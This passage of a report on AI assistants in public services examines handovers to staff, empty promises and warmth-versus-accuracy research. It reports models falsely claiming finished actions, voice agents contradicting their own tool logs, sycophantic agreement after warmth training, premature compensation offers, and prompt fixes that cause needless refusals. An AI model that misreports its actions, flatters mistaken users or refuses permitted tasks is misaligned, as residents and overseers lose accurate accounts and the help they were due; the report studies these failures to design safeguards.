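2. The software compares the answer with the phrases for each workflow.
3. If it finds a match, it asks the caller to confirm the topic, for example a storm.
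4. A caller who says no goes to a call-taker.
5. A caller who says yes can get a text message with a link to the right web page, after which the call ends.

Callers can also leave the workflow at several points and join the queue to speak to a person. The software's guess therefore takes effect only after the caller confirms it, and a wrong guess usually means the caller has to answer one extra question.

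The workflows ran 74,601 times between May 2024 and February 2025, or about 285 times a day. There were 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the same period of 2022. The software does not explain the whole drop, because the county also hired a company to handle notices of cars towed from private property, which had accounted for 19,318 entries in 2022. Kane does not report how many diverted callers found what they needed, or whether any of them had an emergency.

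Conversational voice assistants have since spread to many other counties. Government Technology's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that San Diego County's non-emergency line receives up to 400,000 calls a year and that trained people still answer 911. Officials there said the assistant had diverted nearly 20 per cent of non-emergency traffic within weeks of its launch. In Lake County, an assistant handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Officials in Volusia County, Florida, said theirs had resolved 98.5 per cent of non-emergency reports, according to FOX 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*.

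These measure workload. To judge safety, a county would need to know how many urgent calls its assistant treated as routine. It could estimate this by having staff listen to a random sample of the calls that never reached them.

Callers reach a person in different ways. In La Crosse County, Wisconsin, certain keywords trigger an immediate transfer to a 911 dispatcher, and callers can ask for a human at any time, Police1 reports. That option matters in emergencies where the caller uses none of the keywords. In Clark County, Washington, the call-taker receives the information the assistant has collected along with the call, according to CRESA's *Meet AVA*, so that a caller in an emergency does not have to repeat it.

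New Orleans has gone further and plans to use AI on 911 itself, though in a narrow role. Orleans Parish Communication District's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), a news report on the website of the city's 911 agency, describes the plan. When many people call about one incident, the software asks each caller whether that is the reason for the call. Those who say no go to a human dispatcher, and those who say yes can receive information or updates. A driver trapped in the crash that everyone else is reporting would also truthfully say yes, so a second question, such as whether the caller is hurt or in danger, would make the rule safer. The report revises a July version, also on the website, Orleans Parish Communication District's *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers* (2026), which suggests that software will replace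 people.

### After the handover

A handover only helps if the person who takes over can still solve the problem. The best evidence on this comes from online shopping. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment with 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, in August 2024. About half, chosen at random, supervised an AI system that handled standard requests, while the others dealt with every chat themselves.

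The AI system began 11,069 chats, and staff took over in 65 per cent of them. The table compares the chats that staff took over, and those the system finished alone, with similar chats that a person handled from the start.

| How the handover began | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the request too hard for the AI | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
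| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No handover | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

Workers rescued the chats that were simply too hard for the AI, though this took some extra time. They did much worse with customers who were already upset. In those chats they sent about nine messages on average, compared with ten in the other handovers, and they asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, but were just as empathetic. Wang and colleagues think the workers put in less effort because they saw little chance of repairing the conversation. The software tended to detect frustration late in a chat, whereas the other two kinds of handover came much earlier.

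The chats that went badly may have been harder from the start, and matching them with similar chats cannot fully rule this out. The AI system also dates from 2024, and a current model would probably fail less often. But the finding about timing applies well to the water department. MEDICAL-1 transfers the resident to a human because her first message, at 7:40 p.m., mentions oxygen. A rule triggered by signs of anger would leave her with the assistant until after it had failed her.

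### When nobody picks up

MEDICAL-1 can only put the case in a queue. If no one is on duty to read it, the resident has gained nothing.

Many emergency centres are short of staff. In a 2023 industry survey, more than a third of American dispatch centres had vacancy rates above 30 per cent, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin in What's Expected to Be an AI Revolution for 911 Centers*. City of Los Angeles' *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* reports that the city hired 144 trainee call-takers in 2024 but only 56 in 2025, and expected 94 of the 144 to have qualified by the end of that year. Short staffing is one reason centres buy automated assistants, so the centres that rely on them most may have the fewest people to take over a call.

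Waiting times also rise much faster than the number of cases. Suppose one person takes handovers at night and can deal with *μ* = 10 an hour, while *λ* arrive each hour at random times. If the length of the conversations also varies at random, the average wait in hours is

*W* = *λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*))

With five handovers an hour, a resident waits six minutes on average. With nine, the wait is 54 minutes, and with ten or more the queue keeps growing. A storm or an extra check with a high false-alarm rate could easily cause such an increase. The resident with the flooded basement would then wait behind people whose messages were flagged just for containing the word "oxygen".

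Putting urgent cases first helps only if the department can tell them from false alarms, and the union gives every case the same verdict. But the engine also records which checks flagged each message, so staff could start with the messages flagged by at least two. With the invented rates above, and if the checks err independently, these would include about 35 of the 50 urgent messages and only 11 routine ones. Another 13 urgent messages would be left among some 575 false alarms, so staff would still need to review the rest of the queue.

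The rule itself should also state what happens if nobody responds. For example:

```
MEDICAL-1   transfer the case to staff now
            not accepted after 5 minutes   -> phone the on-call supervisor
            not accepted after 10 minutes  -> phone the resident with a recorded

message giving the emergency number,

and log a failed handover
```

"Accepted" must mean that a named person has opened the case. Until then, the reply should not tell the resident that someone has taken over, for the same reason that the host does not tell her a crew is coming until it has a work-order number. The reply can give her the emergency number immediately, because this does not depend on the department's staffing.

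Handschuh and colleagues require the cautious outcome in their pattern to lead to a person or a later step. A department with no one on duty between midnight and six does not meet this condition, however many checks it adds. A better rule for those hours would connect the resident directly to a service that is open all night.

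## Can sympathetic wording make a promise that no rule approved?

If nobody is on duty, the resident with the flooded basement stays in a queue until someone opens her case. The language model drafting her reply could still write, "Don't worry, someone will be with you soon." This sentence contains no figure, so the digit test would accept it, and it needs no tool call, so it never reaches a gate.

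Tone and content are hard to separate here because the comfort comes from the claim that somebody is coming. Without that claim, only "don't worry" is left, which would do little to comfort someone with sewage in her basement.

### Why residents want more than the decision

A city could avoid the risk by sending only the decisions, but some residents would miss the sympathy. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people about Atlanta's chatbot for 311, the city's non-emergency service, and on 144 survey comments. One woman had reported scooters she had to step over on the sidewalk. She wanted a human being to see her photo and say, "Oh my gosh, look at what that woman has to deal with!"

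Interviewees also wanted to know which department had their case, what stage it had reached and when to expect a result. The chatbot showed them only whether a case was open or closed. According to a city official, the case system closed the chatbot's cases automatically at a deadline, even if nobody had fixed the problem. Another interviewee, who was glad to know the chatbot was a computer, would call 311 to reach a person.

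Zhou and colleagues argue that a chatbot should show how many neighbours have reported the same problem instead of simulating warmth. "Four other households on your street have reported sewage tonight" could make a resident feel less alone, and code can take the number from the city's records. However, most of the study's interviewees were already interested in civic life. Its chatbot also matched keywords instead of using a language model, so some of the coldness may have come from clumsy software.

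One survey comment proposed a message for overdue cases, in which the city would admit the delay and "ask that a customer agent reach out". The message is considerate, but it also promises contact from a member of staff. If the software sends it without creating a task for anyone, the city will let the resident down a second time.

### Sorting reassurances

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, offer a way to tell such promises from harmless politeness. They call a promise of later action an empty commitment if nothing in the system is able to carry it out. They write a commitment as

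*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, *φ*, *α*, *ρ*, *δ*⟩

Here *x* owes *y* action *α* within time *δ* once condition *φ* holds, unless *ρ* releases *x* from the obligation. In "someone will be with you soon", *y* is the resident and *δ* is "soon", but *α* could be either a crew's visit or a conversation with a member of staff.

A commitment can be empty for three reasons:

- **Capability.** No tool performs the action, as when an assistant without email promises to email a summary.
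- **Time.** The assistant will not be running when the action is due, and it has no way to schedule it.
- **Other people.** Somebody else must act, and the assistant cannot assign the work to them.

Even if a suitable tool exists, a promise is unsupported unless the model calls that tool in the same turn. A related failure is the false action claim, which describes an action as done when no tool call performed it.

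| Sentence | What the resident would probably conclude | How the definition treats it |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't worry, someone will be with you soon." | A person is coming, so she can stay where she is | A promise about other people, empty unless the system can assign the work |
| "I'll check on you in an hour." | The assistant will write to her at about 8:40 | Empty if the assistant runs only when she writes |
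| "I'll remember that your father is on oxygen." | She need not mention it again | Empty if later conversations have no access to it |
| "I've told the crew about the oxygen." | The crew knows | A false action claim if no tool call sent the message |
| "Send me a photo and I'll add it to your case." | A photo would help | A promise that depends on her next message, counted separately |
| "Feel free to write again." | Very little | Politeness |
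| "Don't worry about the bill for now." | She can pay later | Not covered, because it promises no action |

The definition covers only what the service will do after the reply. It leaves out permission to pay late and an admission that the fee was unfair, so a city would have to check for these separately.

### How often models promise what they cannot do

Tang and colleagues tested this with 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a call from someone about a charge. They took 140 from existing collections of voice commands and customer-support messages, and wrote the other 153 from templates. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request in five tool setups. Each model was set up as a general assistant and as a support agent for an invented utility company, with and without a description of what the system could do, which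 produced 23,440 replies in total.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, extracted the promises from each reply without knowing which tools had been available. Code then compared each promise with the available tools and the calls made, and the model judged only the unclear cases. In a separate step, GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether the reply declined the request, asked a question or claimed a finished action.

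Two people labelled 300 of the replies, including 100 that both labelled. They agreed almost completely on those 100, with a kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The automatic checker matched 77 per cent of the human labels. It found 92 per cent of the failures that the people had marked, but 31 per cent of the failures it reported were replies that they considered acceptable.

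The table shows how often the four small models failed when acting as a general assistant with no description of the system. A failure is an empty commitment, a false claim about an action, or a promise made without the necessary tool call.

| Setup | What the assistant could use | Failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nothing | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | A clock, a calculator and document search | 32.8% |
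| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus reminders and scheduled tasks | 14.8% |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes for later conversations | 28.8% |
| Tickets | Basic tools, plus a way to pass work to staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2 per cent of replies contained an empty commitment and another 8.7 per cent made a false claim, such as "Done! I've set a reminder." Even if every failure that people might dispute counts as acceptable, the total failure rate is at least 31.5 per cent.

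The choice of requests raised this figure. Across both roles, the models failed on 52 per cent of the template requests without tools, compared with 26 per cent of the voice commands and 12 per cent of the support messages. Requests to remember something for next time had the highest failure rate, at 82 per cent. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged only 0.17 per cent of replies for empty commitments or false claims, and most of those were false alarms. Few of those users had asked for anything to happen later, but people who write to a water department usually do.

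Without tools, the small models failed less often when they acted as a utility's support agent, in 30.6 per cent of replies. But 27 per cent of their promises in this role were on behalf of colleagues, compared with 1 per cent when they acted as a general assistant. A city's assistant also speaks for an organisation, so it is likely to make empty promises such as "someone will be with you soon". These promises were no longer empty once the support agent could create tickets.

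Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of its replies, and it made no false claim in any of its 5,860 replies. It usually said that it could not do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could arrange it. It also judged its own replies, which may have made the result look better, but the gap is large. A city that can use a strong model should see far fewer empty promises than one that must run a small model on its own server, as Tlaxcala does.

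A model that has a useful tool may still fail to call it. With the scheduler, the small models failed to make the call for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked the user a question. Llama failed for 9.6 per cent and Gemma for none. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for 1.2 per cent, with a margin of error that includes zero. The checker tested only whether the model made a suitable call, so a reminder set for the wrong day counted as a promise kept.

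### Three fixes and their costs

Tang and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce the failures. The first adds a few facts to the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second instructs the model to call the right tool for any later action, never to promise an action without that call, and to say plainly when no tool can help. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail.

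Each fix can also make a model refuse a task it can do, such as setting a reminder when it has a scheduler. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the small models.

| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions in the prompt | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

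The facts helped models without tools state what they could not do, but did not make models with a scheduler use it more reliably. The instructions prevented many more failures, but also led to the most needless refusals. With the scheduler, rewriting had the fewest failures and the fewest needless refusals, though it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points in the memory setup.

The advantage of rewriting is probably somewhat overstated, because the same checker chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results. If it missed a promise the first time, it would probably miss it again and count the reply as a success. Rewriting also doesn't change the tool calls, so someone who asked for a reminder gets an honest reply but still no reminder. In the basement case, the equivalent would be a truthful message that no crew was coming. The water department avoids this by having SEWER-1 open the work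 order before the model writes anything.

### What voice agents said and did

A caller may hear a promise before any check has run. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents in 3,300 simulated calls to a bank's card service. The agents could look up customers, freeze or cancel cards and order replacements. A language model graded each call from the conversation and the log of tool calls and results.

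The researchers found at least 27 cases, across 10 of the 11 agents, in which an agent's words did not match the log. In 14 of them, nothing in the log supported the agent's claim, and in four, the agent contradicted a result it had just received. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the log contained one order and no cancellation.

That is fewer than one mismatch per hundred calls, but the true number is probably higher. Meyer and colleagues counted a mismatch only when the grader explicitly mentioned it in explaining a failed test, and most of the tests were about other things. They had no human-labelled calls to check the grader against, and they work for the company that runs the test platform. Six of the 11 agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and older model, so stronger systems may do better.

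A helpful explanation can also cause harm without promising anything. Some agents correctly refused to act for a caller who had failed the identity check but told the caller which detail was wrong. When callers probed for this, the agents passed only 13 of 33 calls. A water department's assistant that writes "that isn't the phone number we have for you" would likewise tell an impostor which detail to change.

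### Apologies that turn into compensation

Sympathy can also lead a model to offer a remedy. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 scenarios from real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or ride companies. Simulated customers revealed their stories gradually, so a good agent had to ask questions before judging what they deserved.

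The agents often offered compensation before they knew much. In 92 per cent of conversations, Qwen3-32B made an offer in its opening reply, when the customer had revealed about 19 per cent of the details. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best agents overall, made its first offer in the first or second reply in 79 per cent of conversations. Qwen3-32B offered 40 per cent more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on average but received lower ratings for fairness. Very aggressive customers could also push the agents into giving way too easily.

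A written procedure improved the ratings of all four models that received one, but did not consistently lower the amounts they offered. Further training of a small model cut its average offer by almost half and raised its rating from 2.95 to 3.58 out of 5.

The scenarios did not include full company policies, so the agents were not breaking a rule when they offered money early. Ng and colleagues also did not compare them with human agents, who may do the same with an angry customer. Still, a model replying about the late fee could make a similar offer, writing "I'm so sorry, of course we'll take that off" before anyone has looked at the resident's account. The department's fixed sequence settles the fee by rule before the model writes, but the model's reply could still contradict that decision.

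### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

The department might train a model on sympathetic replies to make its assistant warmer. Researchers disagree about whether this would make the model less reliable.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on real conversations in which another model had rewritten the replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The paper's headline figure is a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise on plain questions was 7.4 points. The average was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 12.1 when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

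To test whether training in general was to blame, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. Those models' error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before. This suggests that the warm style caused the damage, although the two sets of replies may have differed in more than warmth.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control that the earlier study lacked by training three models with about 8 billion parameters on the original replies, with no change of tone. The models often lost at least as much accuracy as they did after training on warm replies. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in mathematics fell by 27 points with the original replies and by 23 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues therefore blame the training data, which consisted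 of long conversations, while the tests were mostly single questions.

Both results may be right. Shi's team used almost ten times as many conversations (15,870 compared with 1,617), which may have weakened their small models' original abilities more. A large amount of unsuitable data could do harm in any tone, and a warm tone could add to that harm.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version of each model learned to answer everything warmly, and the other learned to match its tone to the subject, for example by being firm when the user was wrong. Most of the accuracy losses shrank or disappeared. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three models became less honest after the warm training, by 9 to 23 points, and each was less honest than its matched-tone version.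 The test has only 125 questions and the experiment had no neutral version, so the result is inconclusive, but it gives a reason not to make every sentence warm.

The water department would more likely ask for warmth in a prompt than train a model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this approach on two models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the first study, and found smaller, less consistent losses. When the user stated a false belief, errors still rose by up to 14 points. In Shi's tests, a prompt requiring warmth everywhere cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia from 73 to 62 per cent. A prompt requesting warmth about feelings and directness about facts gave the best trivia score. On another model, the fully warm prompt considerably improved performance in mathematics, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the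 task.

In all these experiments, the model had to find the answer itself. The department's model does not, so a loss of medical or mathematical accuracy would not change the fee. The more relevant finding is that warm models tend to agree with upset people who are mistaken. The resident might forget her late fee from eight months ago and write, "This is my first late fee, so you'll waive it, won't you?" A warm model could reply "of course," which the fixed sentence about the $45 would contradict.

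Neither research team tested a model in this narrower role, and most of the models they did test are now old. The department could test its own model by sending it messages from distressed residents who are wrong about their accounts, then counting how many drafts agree with the residents' mistakes.

### Training restraint into the model

A city could also train a model to be both sympathetic and careful about promises. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *NEIGHBOR*, did this for a resident-service platform in a large East Asian city. They trained a model with 235 billion parameters on 7,824 examples of good service, which taught it, among other things, to acknowledge a concern, explain the next step, send residents to the right staff and make no promise beyond its authority.

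In one example, a resident asks whether a charge is correct. The model acknowledges the concern, states the balance from the record and names the office that can review it. It leaves any correction or refund to staff.

An independent expert rated answers to 50 questions without knowing which system had written them. With the same tools, the trained model scored 7.74 out of 10 and the original model 5.86. The trained model did better on 46 questions. Its rating for empathy rose by 2.5 points and its rating for staying within its authority by 1.5, so the training made the answers both warmer and more restrained. The training examples also contained local facts, which may account for some of the overall gain.

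The expert could also raise a red flag for an invented rule or contact, a promise beyond the assistant's authority or a breach of privacy. None of the trained model's 50 answers received one. By the calculation used for the Tlaxcala audit, this is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.1 per cent, or one reply in 14. The result cannot be attributed to the training, because the original model with the same tools received no red flags either. Models without tools received them for 8 to 14 per cent of answers, so access to documents and records probably mattered more. Four-fifths of the questions required only a simple lookup, and one expert did all the rating.

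Training like this could reduce the number of drafts the department has to discard, but it can't show whether a particular reply contains an unapproved promise. Yang and colleagues also restrict what their assistant can do. It can read a resident's records but cannot change them, and staff handle payments, corrections and repairs.

### Rules for the sewage reply

The simplest protection for the water department is to have the model write very little, perhaps one or two sentences about what the resident has told the department and how the situation must feel. Those sentences must not contain any mention of future or completed action by the city, reassurance that things will be fine, opinion on whether the fee was fair, or permission to ignore the fee.

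Every statement about the city's actions comes from a list of approved phrases. The host may use a phrase only if the log contains the entry that supports it.

| Approved phrase | What the log must contain | What to write otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| "We have booked a crew to reach you by 11:40 tonight." | A work-order number with her address and the same time | "We have not been able to book a crew yet. Please call [emergency repair line]." |
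| "[Name] has taken over your case." | A named member of staff has opened it | "Your case is waiting for a member of staff. Nobody has opened it yet." |
| "Your $45 late fee remains payable." | The decision under FEE-1 | "We have not made a decision about your late fee." |
| "We will text you if the crew is delayed." | An active alert on the work order | Nothing |

"We have booked a crew" is better than the department's earlier wording, "A crew will be with you by 11:40", because a work order proves only that a crew was booked.

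Suppose the model ignores its instructions and drafts this opening:

> That sounds frightening, especially with your father at home. Someone will be with you soon, and I'll check on you in an hour. You have enough to deal with tonight, so the fee can wait.

A second model lists every promise, claim of finished work and permission in the draft, and code compares the list with the log. There is a work order, but its deadline is 11:40, and someone watching sewage rise could take "soon" to mean half an hour. Tang's checker would accept this promise because it does not compare times, so the department's check has to be stricter. No scheduled task supports the promise of a message in an hour, and no rule has extended the deadline for the fee. The host could ask for one rewrite and use the template if the rewrite also fails the check.

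The second model will sometimes raise a false alarm, which only makes the reply plainer, and sometimes miss a promise, which then reaches the resident. If the error rates in Tang's experiment carried over, a small model without tools would put a bad promise in about 4,590 of 10,000 replies, and a checker that missed 8 per cent of them would let about 367 through. With GPT-6.1 Sol's rate, about 35 would get through. Limiting the model to one or two sentences should lower both figures, but the department would have to measure by how much.

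Staff should also read a sample of the rejected drafts. If the drafts often include a promise to check on people in an hour, residents may want a follow-up message. The department could then schedule one and add a phrase for it to the list.

The resident would receive this reply:

> That sounds frightening, especially with your father at home. We have booked a crew to reach you by 11:40 tonight. Your case is still waiting for a member of staff to open it. If your father has trouble breathing or his oxygen equipment stops working, call 911 now. You still owe the $45 late fee.

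This is less comforting than the draft, but it tells her that the crew may take four hours and that nobody has read her case. She needs both facts to decide whether to take her father to her sister's house.

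## Do the rules receive the right facts?

The resident learns from the reply that her case is waiting for a member of staff. This happened because the rule engine received "yes" for medical equipment. If it had wrongly received "no", her case would have stayed in the ordinary queue, and the record of the decision would still have looked complete and orderly to a supervisor.

In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had language models turn tax law, baggage policies and other rules into programs, together with the facts of each case. The best result on the hardest tax calculations was 44.4 per cent correct. Some programs crashed, which at least makes the failure visible, but many ran normally and returned a wrong answer. Because the models encoded both the rules and the facts, the test does not show how many errors came from misread facts.

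### Four facts at 97 per cent

Most eligibility decisions need several facts at once. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for behavioural health organisations in which GPT-4 extracts a person's age, monthly income and savings, and fixed formulas then assess which benefits the person can get. Suppose a city's formulas also need the size of the household, and the model reads each of the four facts correctly 97 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it reads all four correctly in

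0.97<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.885

or 88.5 per cent of cases. About one case in nine reaches the rules with at least one wrong value. To get all four right in 95 per cent of cases, the model would have to read each one correctly 98.7 per cent of the time.

Real errors tend to cluster, because one long and confused message can cause mistakes in several facts. Depending on how much the errors overlap, the share of cases with all four facts correct is between 88 and 97 per cent. A wrong value also does not always change the decision. An income that is $40 too high matters only for someone close to the limit.

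Accuracy is below 97 per cent for some kinds of input. When Singh and colleagues gave models images instead of text, the best one got 67.2 per cent of the values exactly right. At that rate, a model would read all four facts correctly in only one case in five, so a city that accepts photographs of payslips should test them separately.

### BeNYfits and its successors

*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, February 2025) describes an early test of eligibility interviews. Its benchmark, BeNYfits, uses the plain-English requirements of 82 benefits in New York City, including tax credits, housing and food assistance. A single benefit could depend on as many as 18 facts. One language model played a household of up to six people, while the system being tested asked questions and then stated which benefits the household could get.

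The researchers' own system, ProADA, uses a program to plan the interview:

1. A model writes a Python function for each benefit from its requirements.
2. The function runs on an empty record of the household.
3. When it needs a fact that the record lacks, it stops with an error that names the fact.
4. A second model asks the household about this fact and converts the answer into one of the permitted values.
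5. The function runs again, and the interview continues until every function has returned a result.

The researchers scored each system by F1, which combines precision (the share of the benefits it granted that were right) with recall (the share of the right benefits that it granted). GPT-4o, reasoning step by step without a program, scored 35.7 out of 100, slightly below the 36.3 for random guessing. ProADA scored 55.6 (56.2 in the version published that December) and asked almost the same number of questions as GPT-4o alone, about 16 per interview.

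ProADA was a clear improvement, but no city could have relied on it. On households chosen to cover many different routes to eligibility, it found only 39 per cent of the benefits that people were entitled to. On a more typical set of households, its accuracy was 86.8 per cent, but answering "not eligible" every time would have scored 84.5 per cent. One of the researchers conducted some of the interviews personally and was right in 89.7 per cent of 39 decisions.

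Some of these errors had causes other than misread answers. Nobody checked the functions the model wrote, and some were faulty. The system also lost track of which family member it was asking about. It could not continue if a person answered "I don't know", because the function needed a value.

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-5.4, in 240 conversations with simulated residents who needed social services in Indiana. The models had to turn each resident's situation into a search with separate fields for details such as the type of service, place, times and documents. GPT-5.4 did best but got every field right in only 38.75 per cent of the conversations. Even with residents who answered clearly, no model exceeded 66.67 per cent.

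Some residents contradicted themselves once, for example by saying both that Thursday morning suited them and that they could not do it. They would give the correct fact if the model asked, but the models rarely asked, and none got every field right in more than 15 per cent of these conversations.

Li and colleagues scored the facts separately from the outcome, which the earlier benchmark had not done. The best model selected the right services in 67.5 per cent of conversations, so it often reached a good result with incomplete or wrong facts. An organisation that checks only outcomes would miss these errors, which would do more damage in a fee calculation, where a wrong income produces a wrong fee, than in a search, where several different queries can return the right result.

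### What a quotation proves

The water department's check on quotations is an example of the pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call Model as Sensor. Their own example, a service agreement between two companies, adds a second test. A rule accepts a statement only if its quotation is genuine and the statement is of a kind that the rules allow for a contract. Statements about who the customer and the provider are can pass, but a statement about the governing law can't, even with a perfect quotation, because the rules don't list it as an allowed kind.

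The host can also check that the value occurs inside the quotation. This works for names and amounts, since "Acme AG" occurs in "Acme AG (the Customer)", but not in the case of the resident's father, where the value is "yes" and the quotation is "he's on oxygen".

Checking quotations catches only one of two kinds of error. *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes hallucination, where the model supplies a value that isn't in the source, from omission, where it misses one that is. The host can catch an invented quotation, but if the model overlooks the oxygen, there is no quotation to check.

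Requiring exact quotations can also discard correct facts. With one 8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the share of values extracted correctly from 60 to 45 per cent. Handschuh and colleagues conclude that the rule has to suit the model's ability to quote. A city with a small local model could ignore differences in spacing and capital letters when checking quotations. It could also number the sentences in the message, ask the model for a sentence number and use code to copy that sentence. It would have to measure whether either change recovers the lost values without letting more errors through.

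Whether extraction saves money depends on how often the facts are used. Extracting facts from a collection of 100 agreements cost 43.6 cents, while a model without rules cost 1.2 cents per question. Extraction would therefore recover its cost after about 36 questions, if later answers cost almost nothing. An archive of contracts might easily receive that many questions, but a city usually reads a resident's message for one decision.

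### A second reading and the option of not knowing

A city can have the model read each message twice and accept a value only if both readings agree. Handschuh and colleagues recommend treating a disagreement as "unclear" and passing it on.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used 100 invented tax cases to measure the drawbacks of requiring agreement. They compared complete answers, not single facts.

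| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax, one attempt | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, two attempts must agree | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| o3 writes a program, one attempt | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3, two programs must agree | 65 | 9 | 26 |

For GPT-5, the second attempt removed 15 wrong answers and three right ones. For o3, it removed six wrong answers and ten right ones. The researchers assigned each unanswered case a cost of $270, the average cost of filing a tax return. On that basis, the second attempt raised o3's average cost per case from $47 to $78. Both models still gave nine wrong answers when their two attempts agreed, so repetition does not catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

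A closed list of values, such as the department's "yes", "no" and "unclear", takes fewer resources. The "unclear" option matters because it lets the model avoid giving an answer that its input doesn't support. *PhantomFill* (2026) sets out a test in which a model answers the same question in prose, in a form that allows "insufficient evidence" and in a form that requires every field. One form asks for a customer's mood, main complaints and a representative quotation from a telephone call, but the model receives only the words "call audio not transcribed", so anything it enters about the customer is invented.

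Allowing "unclear" creates more work, though, because each such answer needs its own rule and usually a question to the resident or a few minutes of a staff member's time.

### Asking the records and asking the resident

The surest way to avoid misreading a fact is to take it from a record. If two of the four facts in the earlier example came from reliable records, all four would be right in about 94 per cent of cases. The water department already takes the late fee and the earlier waiver from records.

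A record can also be more current than what a person has told the authority. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces a decision about CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A man in San Diego applied in April 2020. In June, the county received a payment report showing that he had been approved for $900 in unemployment benefit every two weeks. It moved to end his food benefits because his income exceeded the limit for one person. He asked for a hearing and kept his benefits while he waited. The hearing decision upheld the county's action.

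The hearing was still necessary, because records can be wrong too, or may show only what somebody ordered. A closed work order for a sewer is poor evidence that the resident's basement is dry. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that help patients, includes a similar case, in which a man has asked for a grab bar in his home. The agent must find out from him what has happened with the installation instead of relying on a referral or work order.

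Asking her to confirm the extracted facts can reveal both omissions and inventions. Handschuh and colleagues consider a similar step, in which the system shows a person how it has understood a question, the main safeguard against a correct answer to the wrong question. The department's version could read:

> We understood that sewage is inside your home and that nobody there depends on medical equipment. Is that right?

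Code should build this sentence from the stored values. If the model wrote it from her message, the sentence might mention the oxygen correctly while the field still contained "no", and she would confirm a summary that didn't match the value the rules used.

Confirmation takes an extra message, and some people will not reply, just as more than half of the residents who received Tlaxcala's menus left without choosing. Others will press "yes" without reading. If the model made a mistake, the file will then record it as the resident's own statement, which would make it harder for her to dispute later. The department should keep her original message beside the confirmed values. It should also send the crew before she confirms anything, because a mistaken visit does less harm than leaving a flooded household to wait for a form.

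### The same complaint in 36 styles

Reading facts separately also reduces the influence of a resident's writing style. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured this influence when models chose a remedy directly. The main test used 1,000 real complaints from American customers of financial companies. Two models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, areas, education levels and social positions. Three systems then chose no action, a correction without payment, or a payment.

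Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous remedies, but the share that received money never differed by more than half a percentage point. Changes to relevant facts, such as a documented bank error, affected the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as style did.

Decisions on individual complaints varied more than these averages show. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 per cent with GPT-5-mini. The rate was between 2.6 and 3.3 per cent with Jev, a system that returns probabilities for the three remedies. With GPT-5-mini, 22.9 per cent of complaints led to an award of money when written in some styles but not in others.

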